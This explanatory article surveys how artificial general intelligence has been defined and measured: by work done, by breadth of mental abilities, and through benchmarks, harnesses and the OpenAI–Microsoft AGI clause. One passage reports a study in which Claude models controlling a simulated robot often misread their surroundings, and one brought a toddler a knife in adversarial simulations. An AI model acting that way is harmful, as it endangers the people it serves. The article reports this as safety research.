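# How artificial general intelligence is defined and measured, and what limits its value at work

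## Where the term came from and what a definition has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability. Some people define it more precisely by the work a system can do, others by the breadth of its mental abilities, and others by how efficiently it learns new skills. The same model can therefore count as AGI under one definition and fall well short under another. There is also no generally accepted test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out after executives at NVIDIA and OpenAI said AGI had arrived.

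Most of the systems in dispute have a language model at their core. This is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, then trained further to answer questions, write code and work through problems. On its own, a model takes in text (often images too) and produces text. To do anything else, it needs a harness, the software around the model. The harness determines which tools the model can use, what information is kept between requests and how much of a long conversation stays in the model's input, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. An agent is a model in a harness that takes many steps towards a goal, such as repairing a faulty program, without a person directing each one.

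### The history of the term

Artificial intelligence began in the 1950s as an attempt to build a general-purpose thinking machine. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, was still predicting that a machine would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and "play office politics", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. No such machine appeared, and during the 1970s and 1980s most researchers turned to building systems for particular domains, as Wang (2007) describes in the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence*. This work is called narrow AI. A well-known example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess.

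The phrase "artificial general intelligence" dates from the same year. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. He feared that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would make any confrontation between well-matched military powers unstable. By AGI he meant systems that equal or exceed the human brain "in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can serve in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle.

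Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, also came up with "artificial general intelligence", without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with human-level breadth, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and asked friends for alternatives, and Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested the phrase. Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* dates this to "2002 or so"; *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives 2001. Goertzel did not much love the phrase, but he preferred it to "strong AI", then a common alternative. This was partly because calling some AI strong implied that the rest was weak, which seemed a needless insult to the people who had built Deep Blue, and partly because philosophers already used "strong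 AI" for a thesis of John Searle's about machines and minds.

Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, wrote that they were naming a body of work that had never had a name. Their definition covers systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems they did not know about "at the time of their creation". Gubrud had emphasized replacing people in operations, while Goertzel and Pennachin emphasized learning what the makers did not foresee, so the term carried two different standards before anyone had a system worth measuring against either.

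The term was also a complaint. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that researchers took it up because they thought their colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, found it pejorative because it implied that everybody else's work was frivolous. Some of that narrow work later helped AI as a whole. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, in people or in machines, because different problems call for different abilities and some of those abilities conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly. Goertzel partly agrees, accepting that no real system will ever be totally general. He and Wang argued in 2007 that an AGI must have the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience", but need not actually solve every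 one.

### Tests that set a single task

Long before the term existed, Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play this imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

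Turing thought the game's questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour, and his examples range from a sonnet to a chess problem. In one of them, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the imagined witness pauses for about half a minute before answering 105,621, which is a hundred too low. The difficulty is that a machine that plays well hides its strengths and copies human mistakes, so the result depends on resemblance to a person as well as on ability.

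Experiments with language models support this. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had participants talk for five minutes with either a person or a program. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real humans and 22% for ELIZA, a simple imitation psychotherapist from 1966. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) returned to a three-party game, in which each participant questioned a person and a program at once. Participants chose GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual person. They chose GPT-4o 21% of the time and ELIZA 23%. But GPT-4o could write working code, while ELIZA could do little more than turn people's sentences back into questions, so a test that scores them about equally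 is not measuring breadth of ability. Participants' reasoning in the 2024 experiment also relied more on style and social manner than on intelligence as people traditionally understand it.

The coffee test began as a prediction that no machine would ever pass it. In a 2007 interview Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, said "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee", because a robot would have to get into a house, find the kitchen and recognise the coffee machine, which takes a person ten or twenty years of life to learn. Others later turned the remark into a criterion that AGI will have arrived when a machine can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post that quotes the interview, already contains the main objection, which is that engineers can build a machine just to make coffee, even if a person may need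 years of general learning first. Kasparov spent his life learning chess, but Deep Blue didn't have to, because its programmers did the learning and wrote the results into the program.

Robots have since come close to passing Wozniak's test. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* describes an arm that searches for a mug in drawers with unfamiliar opening mechanisms, then measures out the coffee and water. Adcock (2026), the head of the robot maker Figure, reported that its humanoid had done tasks in 30 rented homes without any new training. Digital Journal's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies say their robots can greet visitors and serve them coffee, but that robots still cannot do several tasks at once. Passing the test would be hard, but it would not show what else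 a machine could do. Failing it can mislead too, because a language model without a body fails however many theorems it can prove.

Researchers now rely mostly on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare AI systems with each other or with people. A larger set of tasks helps, but somebody still has to decide which tasks belong in it and what a good score would mean.

### Five choices

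Anyone who defines AGI has to decide which tasks count, which people to use as the standard, whether to judge the model or the whole system, whether learning counts or only performance, and whether to set a threshold or a scale. Many public claims about AGI leave several of these questions open.

The range of tasks that definitions of AGI cover has shrunk over the years. Gubrud's definition covered mines and aircraft. Laundry is harder for computers than calculation, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox, and Mitchell told Scientific American that as the trouble with physical objects persisted, common definitions dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of mental tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. This omission matters if written tests can't stand in for physical ones, and *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson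 and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that they can. The study put five of Anthropic's Claude models through six everyday situations, first in writing and then controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but with the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

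The meaning of "human-level" varies just as much, because a human baseline is the scores of a stated group of people on the same tasks and so depends on who is in the group. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his colleagues chose a well-educated adult, Fortune (2026) reports. ARC Prize, which publishes the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks, tested about 500 members of the public on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games that come without instructions. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the people who completed it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Because this leaves out people who never finished the level, it sets a higher standard than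 the performance of everyone who tried.

A definition has to settle whether to judge the model alone or the whole system, because the same model can score very differently in different systems. In September 2026 ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. Astra's best score in it was 62.7%. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, and Astra reached 99.9% in it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect in an earlier model. Burnell and colleagues favour judging the whole system, since outsiders often cannot separate its parts and people will use the whole system anyway. They admit this awkwardly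 implies that a model gains intelligence from its harness, much as if a person became more intelligent on picking up a calculator.

A definition also has to settle whether a system must be able to learn. One based only on performance would count a machine as AGI if it could already do every existing job, even if it never learned a new one. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition would exclude that machine, and so would that of ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This matters for present models because many learn only during training or from the text they are given. Burnell and colleagues think that robust behaviour requires a system to pick up new knowledge and skills over time and retain them. Continual learning means lasting improvement of this sort on the job, without a new training run by the developer.

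A definition has to settle whether AGI is a threshold that a system crosses at a particular time or a scale on which systems rank higher or lower. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale in 2023, with levels from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. A scale still needs a rule for combining abilities, because AI systems tend to be very strong in some areas and markedly weak in others, and an average hides the weaknesses. Burnell and colleagues avoid averaging by comparing a system with the human distribution separately for each of ten mental faculties. A system could outperform 99% of people on nine faculties and fall below the median on the tenth, and Burnell and colleagues would expect it to struggle with at least some real situations.

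### From scores to work

A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes between systems, which can happen within months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models from earlier in 2026. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported that the new model saturated the benchmark. ARC Prize had said from the start that saturation would not prove AGI, since the games are narrow in scope and have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world.

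A high score can also come from contamination, the leaking of test questions or answers into a model's training data. The model may then be reproducing memorized answers when it appears to reason. Even suspected contamination can make a score hard to trust. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to the problems while developing its model o3, which left outsiders unsure how much of o3's success on them to credit. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test sets and independent auditors, but secrecy may not be enough. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the previous year's results, concluded that models' reasoning at that time still depended on what their knowledge covered, so a model familiar with one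 kind of puzzle might do well on new examples of it and poorly on other kinds.

Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A test of a model's memory for historical events becomes a test of searching if the model can use a search engine. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo raised a similar doubt about the early ARC-AGI puzzles, which used patterns of coloured squares. He told Science News that they might only measure how well a model recognises images, since older language models had solved similar problems when the grids came as text. Professional exams are the hardest case. A bar exam works reasonably well for people because those who can answer its questions usually have many other skills that the exam doesn't test. Mitchell objects that nobody can assume the same of a machine that gets the same mark.

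Employers face this problem directly because they want deployed value, meaning the economic benefit a system yields in use after the cost of checking and correcting its work. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Science News in 2025 that the benchmark results companies report "do not tell us much about capabilities in the real world", though they are reasonable for comparing models. Models have improved enormously since then, but most benchmarks still pose separate problems with known answers, while people at work often have to find out what the problem is, whether it can be solved and when to give up. Burnell and colleagues likewise regard tests of mental ability as no substitute for trying a system on its intended workflow. A model that does poorly there may lack the ability, or it may lack facts about the organisation that no benchmark would have required. The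 obstacle may also be something else, such as cost or permission to act. Defining AGI therefore leaves a second question, which is why strong models deliver less value in organisations than their test scores suggest.

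## Definitions by the work a system can do

The best-known definition of AGI is based on what work a system can do, which is also what employers mostly want to know when choosing one. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that by AGI it means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, it doesn't matter how a system thinks, how it learned or whether it resembles a person. Anyone could in principle judge whether a system qualifies by watching it work, but in practice nearly every word of the definition is open to interpretation.

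### The wording of the charter

"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that works well only while a person steers it. A chatbot that drafts a clause on request would not qualify, however good the clause, but an agent that takes a client's file and returns a finished contract might. OpenAI does not specify how much supervision is too much. A law firm may let a junior lawyer work alone for a week and still have a partner read the result, so a ban on all checking would disqualify most employees too. *The OpenAI Mission*, a public explanation by Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the company's founders, uses the looser phrase "automated systems", which could include machines that need frequent instructions.

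The charter also refers to "systems" in the plural, so a thousand specialised programs, each better than people at one occupation, could together satisfy it even though none of them would be general. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft requires a single system. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. The definition became public through the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman.

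To "outperform" humans could mean doing better, faster or cheaper work, and these can conflict. A bookkeeping system might be faster than any bookkeeper and make fewer mistakes, but its mistakes might cost more to fix. The charter also doesn't specify which humans to compare against. A system might beat the average translator long before it beats the ones a publisher would hire. People also use AI at work, which complicates the comparison. If they can use the same model, the model working alone outperforms them only where their involvement makes the result worse or slower, or isn't worth their wages.

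Small changes in wording can greatly change what a system must do to qualify. Fortune (2025) gave OpenAI's public definition as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human". Under that version, a system only has to match human performance on those tasks, and it doesn't have to do physical work.

"Economically valuable" work presumably means work that somebody would pay for, and the obvious way to measure it is by what people do pay. This leaves out a great deal of useful work, such as a parent's care for a child, which would be counted if a nanny were paid to do it. If two neighbours paid each other for childcare, the amount of paid work would rise, although the children would get much the same care as before.

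### How much is "most"

"Most" means more than half, but it could mean more than half of all jobs, tasks, hours or wages. Suppose every job consists of ten tasks, and a system outperforms people at nine of them in each. It is then better at 90% of tasks but cannot take over any job by itself.

Automation changes prices, so counting work by money can give different results for a system whose abilities haven't changed, even though money seems the natural choice for a definition about economic value. Suppose an economy pays 100 units in wages, and AI takes over tasks worth 60 of them. If the price of those tasks then falls by 90%, buyers pay 6 units for them, while people still earn 40 units for everything else. AI does most of the economically valuable work at the old prices, but only 13% of it (6 of 46 units) at the new ones.

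AI's tasks would make up more than half of the total at the new prices only if they had made up more than about 91% of the old wage bill. If *s* is their share of the old wage bill, they now cost 0.1*s* and the remaining human work costs 1 − *s*, so AI's tasks cost more than the human work only when *s* is above 1/1.1.

This assumes that people buy the same amount of everything as before and that wages for the remaining work stay the same. Neither is likely. People may buy much more of something that costs a tenth of what it did, and those who do work that machines cannot do may be able to charge more for it. Small changes in either assumption would change the result a lot.

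| Prices and quantities | Spending on AI's tasks | Spending on human work | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| New prices, same quantities | 6 | 40 | 13% |
| New prices, seven times as much of AI's tasks bought | 42 | 40 | 51% |
| New prices, same quantities, pay for human work doubled | 6 | 80 | 7% |

Prices from before automation probably come closest to measuring what readers of the charter have in mind, which is how much of people's former work a machine could now do better. But using them means choosing a year, which OpenAI has not done, and kinds of work that appeared later have no price in that year. Prices from after automation instead show where the money goes once work has been automated. "Economically valuable work" could also be read as covering only the work people still get paid for. On that reading, AGI can never arrive gradually, because every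 task a machine takes over drops out of the count and the machine's share stays near zero however much it does.

### Nilsson's employment test and Amodei's "powerful AI"

In 2005, before OpenAI existed, Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which a machine must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, discussed the idea alongside other practical tests in *What is AGI?* (2013). It ranked the employment test as more demanding than a test in which a robot must earn a university degree in the same way as human students.

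Nilsson's standard is lower than OpenAI's in one respect, since it requires acceptable work rather than work that beats a person's. Employers already judge whether work is acceptable when a new employee's trial period ends. Nilsson measured progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. This avoids having to decide what "most" means, although somebody still has to list the jobs and decide whether a rare one counts as much as a common one. Counting jobs also avoids the price problem, because a job stays on the list after its pay collapses. Nilsson argued for building systems that people could teach, much as they train a new employee, rather than a separate machine for each occupation.

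Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and mathematics. It can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and it can complete tasks that take days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei also expected that its developers could run millions of copies at once, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person.

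Amodei's definition of powerful AI depends on what a system can do, whereas OpenAI's also depends on which work the economy values. A fall in the price of translation could therefore affect whether a system meets OpenAI's definition, but not whether it meets Amodei's. A system that did routine office work better than the people now paid for it could satisfy OpenAI's charter without coming near a Nobel laureate in any science. One that excelled at research but was very bad at reception work and patient care might be powerful AI and still not outperform people at "most" work. Amodei's description also includes speed and the number of copies running, so it depends partly on hardware. The same model on a few chips would be just as clever, but it would not be what he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

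### Hard cases

Physical work separates the three definitions most clearly. Nilsson included it, and the sample occupations on his lecture slides range from financial examiner and computer programmer to housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. The charter doesn't exempt physical work either, so whether a system without a body could qualify depends on how much of the economy is physical. If physical work accounted for 40% of all wages, such a system would have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of the remaining work to exceed half of the total. If physical work accounted for more than 50%, no such system could qualify. Countries differ in their mix of work, so the same model could count as AGI in one economy but not in another.

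People also pay for some work because a person does it. Machines have beaten the best human chess players since Deep Blue, yet spectators still pay to watch people play. Whether a chess program outperforms a grandmaster depends on what counts as the grandmaster's work. The program is better at finding good moves, but however skilled it becomes, it cannot provide a contest between two people who can get tired or lose their nerve. The same is true to some degree of live music and much care for the elderly. Such work could also take up a larger share of total spending as machines make everything else cheap, which would make it harder for a system to outperform people at "most" work.

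A machine may be able to do work that it is not allowed to do. Suppose a model diagnoses patients and chooses medicines better than doctors do, but prescribes nothing because it is in a country where only doctors may prescribe. Whether this work counts depends on whether the definition concerns capability or practice. Capability here means what a system can do when it has the information, tools and authority that the task requires. If practice is what counts, a change in the law could turn the same model into AGI. That seems wrong for a definition of intelligence, and Nilsson's version avoids the problem because it concerns what machines are able to do. The practical reading is closer to what an employer cares about, though, because a hospital gets little benefit from prescriptions that nobody is allowed to fill. The phrase "highly autonomous" makes the charter harder to interpret here, since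 a model whose every decision needs a doctor's signature is not working autonomously, even if the doctor always signs.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For nearly seven years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on what counted as AGI. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, according to the announcement by OpenAI (2019). Once OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft's rights would not extend to it. The contract used the charter's definition, in the singular, but the announcement described AGI differently, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one human. Its examples were Curie, Turing and Bach. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".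 A system could meet one of these descriptions but not another.

At first, OpenAI itself was to decide when the clause applied. Its public position, VentureBeat reported, was that the six directors of its non-profit would determine when it had attained AGI. Microsoft therefore risked losing access to the most valuable technology through a decision by the company that would gain from withholding it. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

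A later agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a financial condition to the definition of AGI. According to The Decoder's summary of a report by The Information, systems still had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, but they also had to generate maximum returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes slightly different wording, which required systems with "the ability to generate" those profits. Somebody could in theory certify that ability before OpenAI had earned the money. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

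Profit is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it is a poor measure of intelligence. A company with no competitors might earn $100 billion from one narrow, popular product. A far more capable system might earn little because rivals had something as good and prices had collapsed, as in the wage-bill example. The amounts owed to investors also rose on a schedule. California Insider reported evidence from the Musk trial showing that Microsoft's target return on its $13 billion was $92 billion in January 2023. From 2025, the target would rise by 20% a year, plus adjustments for inflation, until OpenAI met it. The 20% increases alone would double it in about four years. If the threshold for AGI followed such targets, it became harder to reach each year for reasons unrelated to what AI systems could do.

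In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, according to their joint announcement (OpenAI, 2025). They also made less depend on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and now covered models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service would last until AGI. Verification would therefore benefit OpenAI at Microsoft's expense, so both companies had a reason to care who sat on the panel.

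Microsoft and OpenAI did not publish the names of the expert panel's members or the criteria it would use, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. Altman and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, made it clear on a podcast that they had no shared definition of AGI. A few months earlier, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. The definition was an odd thing to leave to outside experts, who would have had to choose among all the readings of the charter's wording with billions of dollars at stake.

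The panel never became important. In February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. In April they amended the agreement. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's revenue payments would run through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The April announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* read it as an apparent reference to the clause.

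Brockman, now OpenAI's president, confirmed this in September 2026, when he told reporters that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). At the same launch he said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Under the previous October's terms, a formal declaration to that effect would have gone to the panel and might have ended the revenue payments. By September it had no contractual effect. The launch materials did not even include results from GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of paid work, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*.

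The companies never seem to have found wording that both could trust. They changed who would decide, reportedly added a sum of money, and then settled on dates, which are easy to verify because they don't depend on any judgment about AI. A researcher can work with a vague definition by reporting results under several readings, but each party to a contract will favour the reading that pays it, so the choice of judge can matter more than the wording. A measure that a court could apply easily, such as profit, may also have little to do with the ability it stands for.

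OpenAI still has a commitment that depends on the term AGI. It promises in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Case-by-case agreements would settle the details, and the charter doesn't name anyone to judge the odds.

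## Definitions by the breadth of mental abilities

Definitions based on work depend on wages, laws and the mix of jobs in an economy. Some researchers avoid this by defining AGI in terms of mental abilities such as reasoning, memory and perception, which a system keeps even if the price of its work collapses. They can borrow from psychologists, who have measured these abilities in people for more than a century. They still have to decide how good a system must be at each ability, and whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. It is also unclear whether a test designed for people measures the same thing in a machine.

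### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a scale with two axes, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Its written English, for example, is compared only with that of fluent, literate speakers. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard, and is either narrow or general.

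| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

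A Competent AGI has to reach the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. It needs metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but it doesn't need a body. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. They thought Competent AGI best matched most earlier ideas of AGI, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter was closer to Virtuoso AGI.

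"Levels of AGI" grades autonomy separately from performance, on six levels: no AI, AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert, and fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people may still choose a lower one. If the law barred a model that diagnoses better than doctors from prescribing, this would affect only its autonomy level. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, makes high autonomy part of its definition of AGI.

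Nobody can apply the scale precisely. Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark, and they didn't specify which tasks one should include or what share of them a general system must pass. They expected only that the share would be very high, though probably below 100%. Their own examples are also hard to reconcile with the definitions. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw. But most people can't draw well, so outperforming them doesn't place it in the top tenth of those who can. They also thought it might be only Competent in practice, since few users knew how to word a request to get its best work.

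Classifying systems only as narrow or general is also a problem. A system that performed expertly on 40% of cognitive tasks would be far too broad to call narrow, but it would not be general either. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

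### The ten-domain score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to supply the missing test. It defines AGI as a system with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult", and scores systems against that standard from 0% to 100%. Its authors include Yoshua Bengio and other prominent AI researchers, as well as Kevin McGrew, one of the main developers of the psychological theory behind the score.

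That theory is called the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory and comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who remember lists of digits well usually also remember lists of words well, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. CHC theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it to some degree.

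Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the broad abilities and made each worth 10% of the total score. The scores below are in percentage points, with a maximum of ten per domain.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
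| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
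| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain consists of narrower abilities, most of them worth one to four points, and a system usually earns the points by passing a threshold. For the two points in science, it needs the top grade in any two of physics, chemistry and biology on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. Four points go to Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which figure completes a pattern. The test uses two private sets of these puzzles, each presented both in words and as pictures. For each form of presentation, a system gets one point for reaching the human median and two for reaching the 90th percentile.

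Some thresholds hide partial progress. To get the four points for rarely inventing facts, a system must meet several conditions, including a hallucination rate below 5% on a set of short factual questions answered without a search engine. A model that cut its rate from 40% to 10% would gain none of these points. The two points for visual reasoning require more than 80% on each of five benchmarks, including one on reading clocks.

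The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a degree. The top Advanced Placement grade often corresponds to about the 80th percentile or better among those who sit the exam. Many graduates would not get that grade in two sciences, and even more would fall short if they also had to reach the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices and solve competition geometry. An ordinary educated person would therefore score below 100% too, so GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean that it has 57% of such a person's abilities.

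Most of the improvement between the two models came from mathematics, reasoning and the ability to handle sound and images, much of which GPT-4 lacked. Both models scored zero on every part of long-term memory storage. To test it, an examiner gives the system something to remember, then starts a new session, typically after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, with external tools such as internet search turned off. The system might have to reproduce a limerick, encrypt a message with a cipher it learned by name, or recall a list of 10 to 20 words with at least 90% accuracy. In other tests, it must remember a week later how a user likes to sign emails.

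Hendrycks and colleagues call the lack of lasting memory perhaps the most significant bottleneck, because a system without it has to learn its circumstances afresh each time. Developers partly compensate by putting a lot of material into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this use of working memory in place of stored memory a "capability contortion". They argue that it takes a lot of computation and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. They take a similar view of search tools that make up for a model's unreliable recall. They suggest adding a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience, a form of continual learning.

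In August 2026, the project page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, a 2025 model that AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* described as "roughly halfway to AGI". Later models would probably do better in some domains. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, which Hendrycks and colleagues relate to the ARC-AGI-3 games, and GPT-6 Astra has since reached 99.9% on those games in one harness. Anyone can grade a newer model on most of the tasks because the paper describes them in words, though different graders may reach different totals.

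No rule converts a score on this scale into one of Google DeepMind's levels. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that the two approaches measure different quantities, and shows why this matters by examining the common claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones found that the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. The claim uses the phrase "well-educated adult" from the ten-domain definition but omits the requirement of breadth, since "many" tasks could all come from the same few domains. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions working alone, so other judges might disagree about the details.

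### The objection to averaging

A total of 57% can describe a system that is moderately good at everything or one that is excellent at half of the domains and hopeless at the rest. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Human abilities depend on each other, since reasoning draws on working memory and learning requires storage, and the weakest part of an engineered system often limits the whole. Fourati therefore replaces the average with a family of averages called generalised means:

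AGI_p = ((1/n) Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

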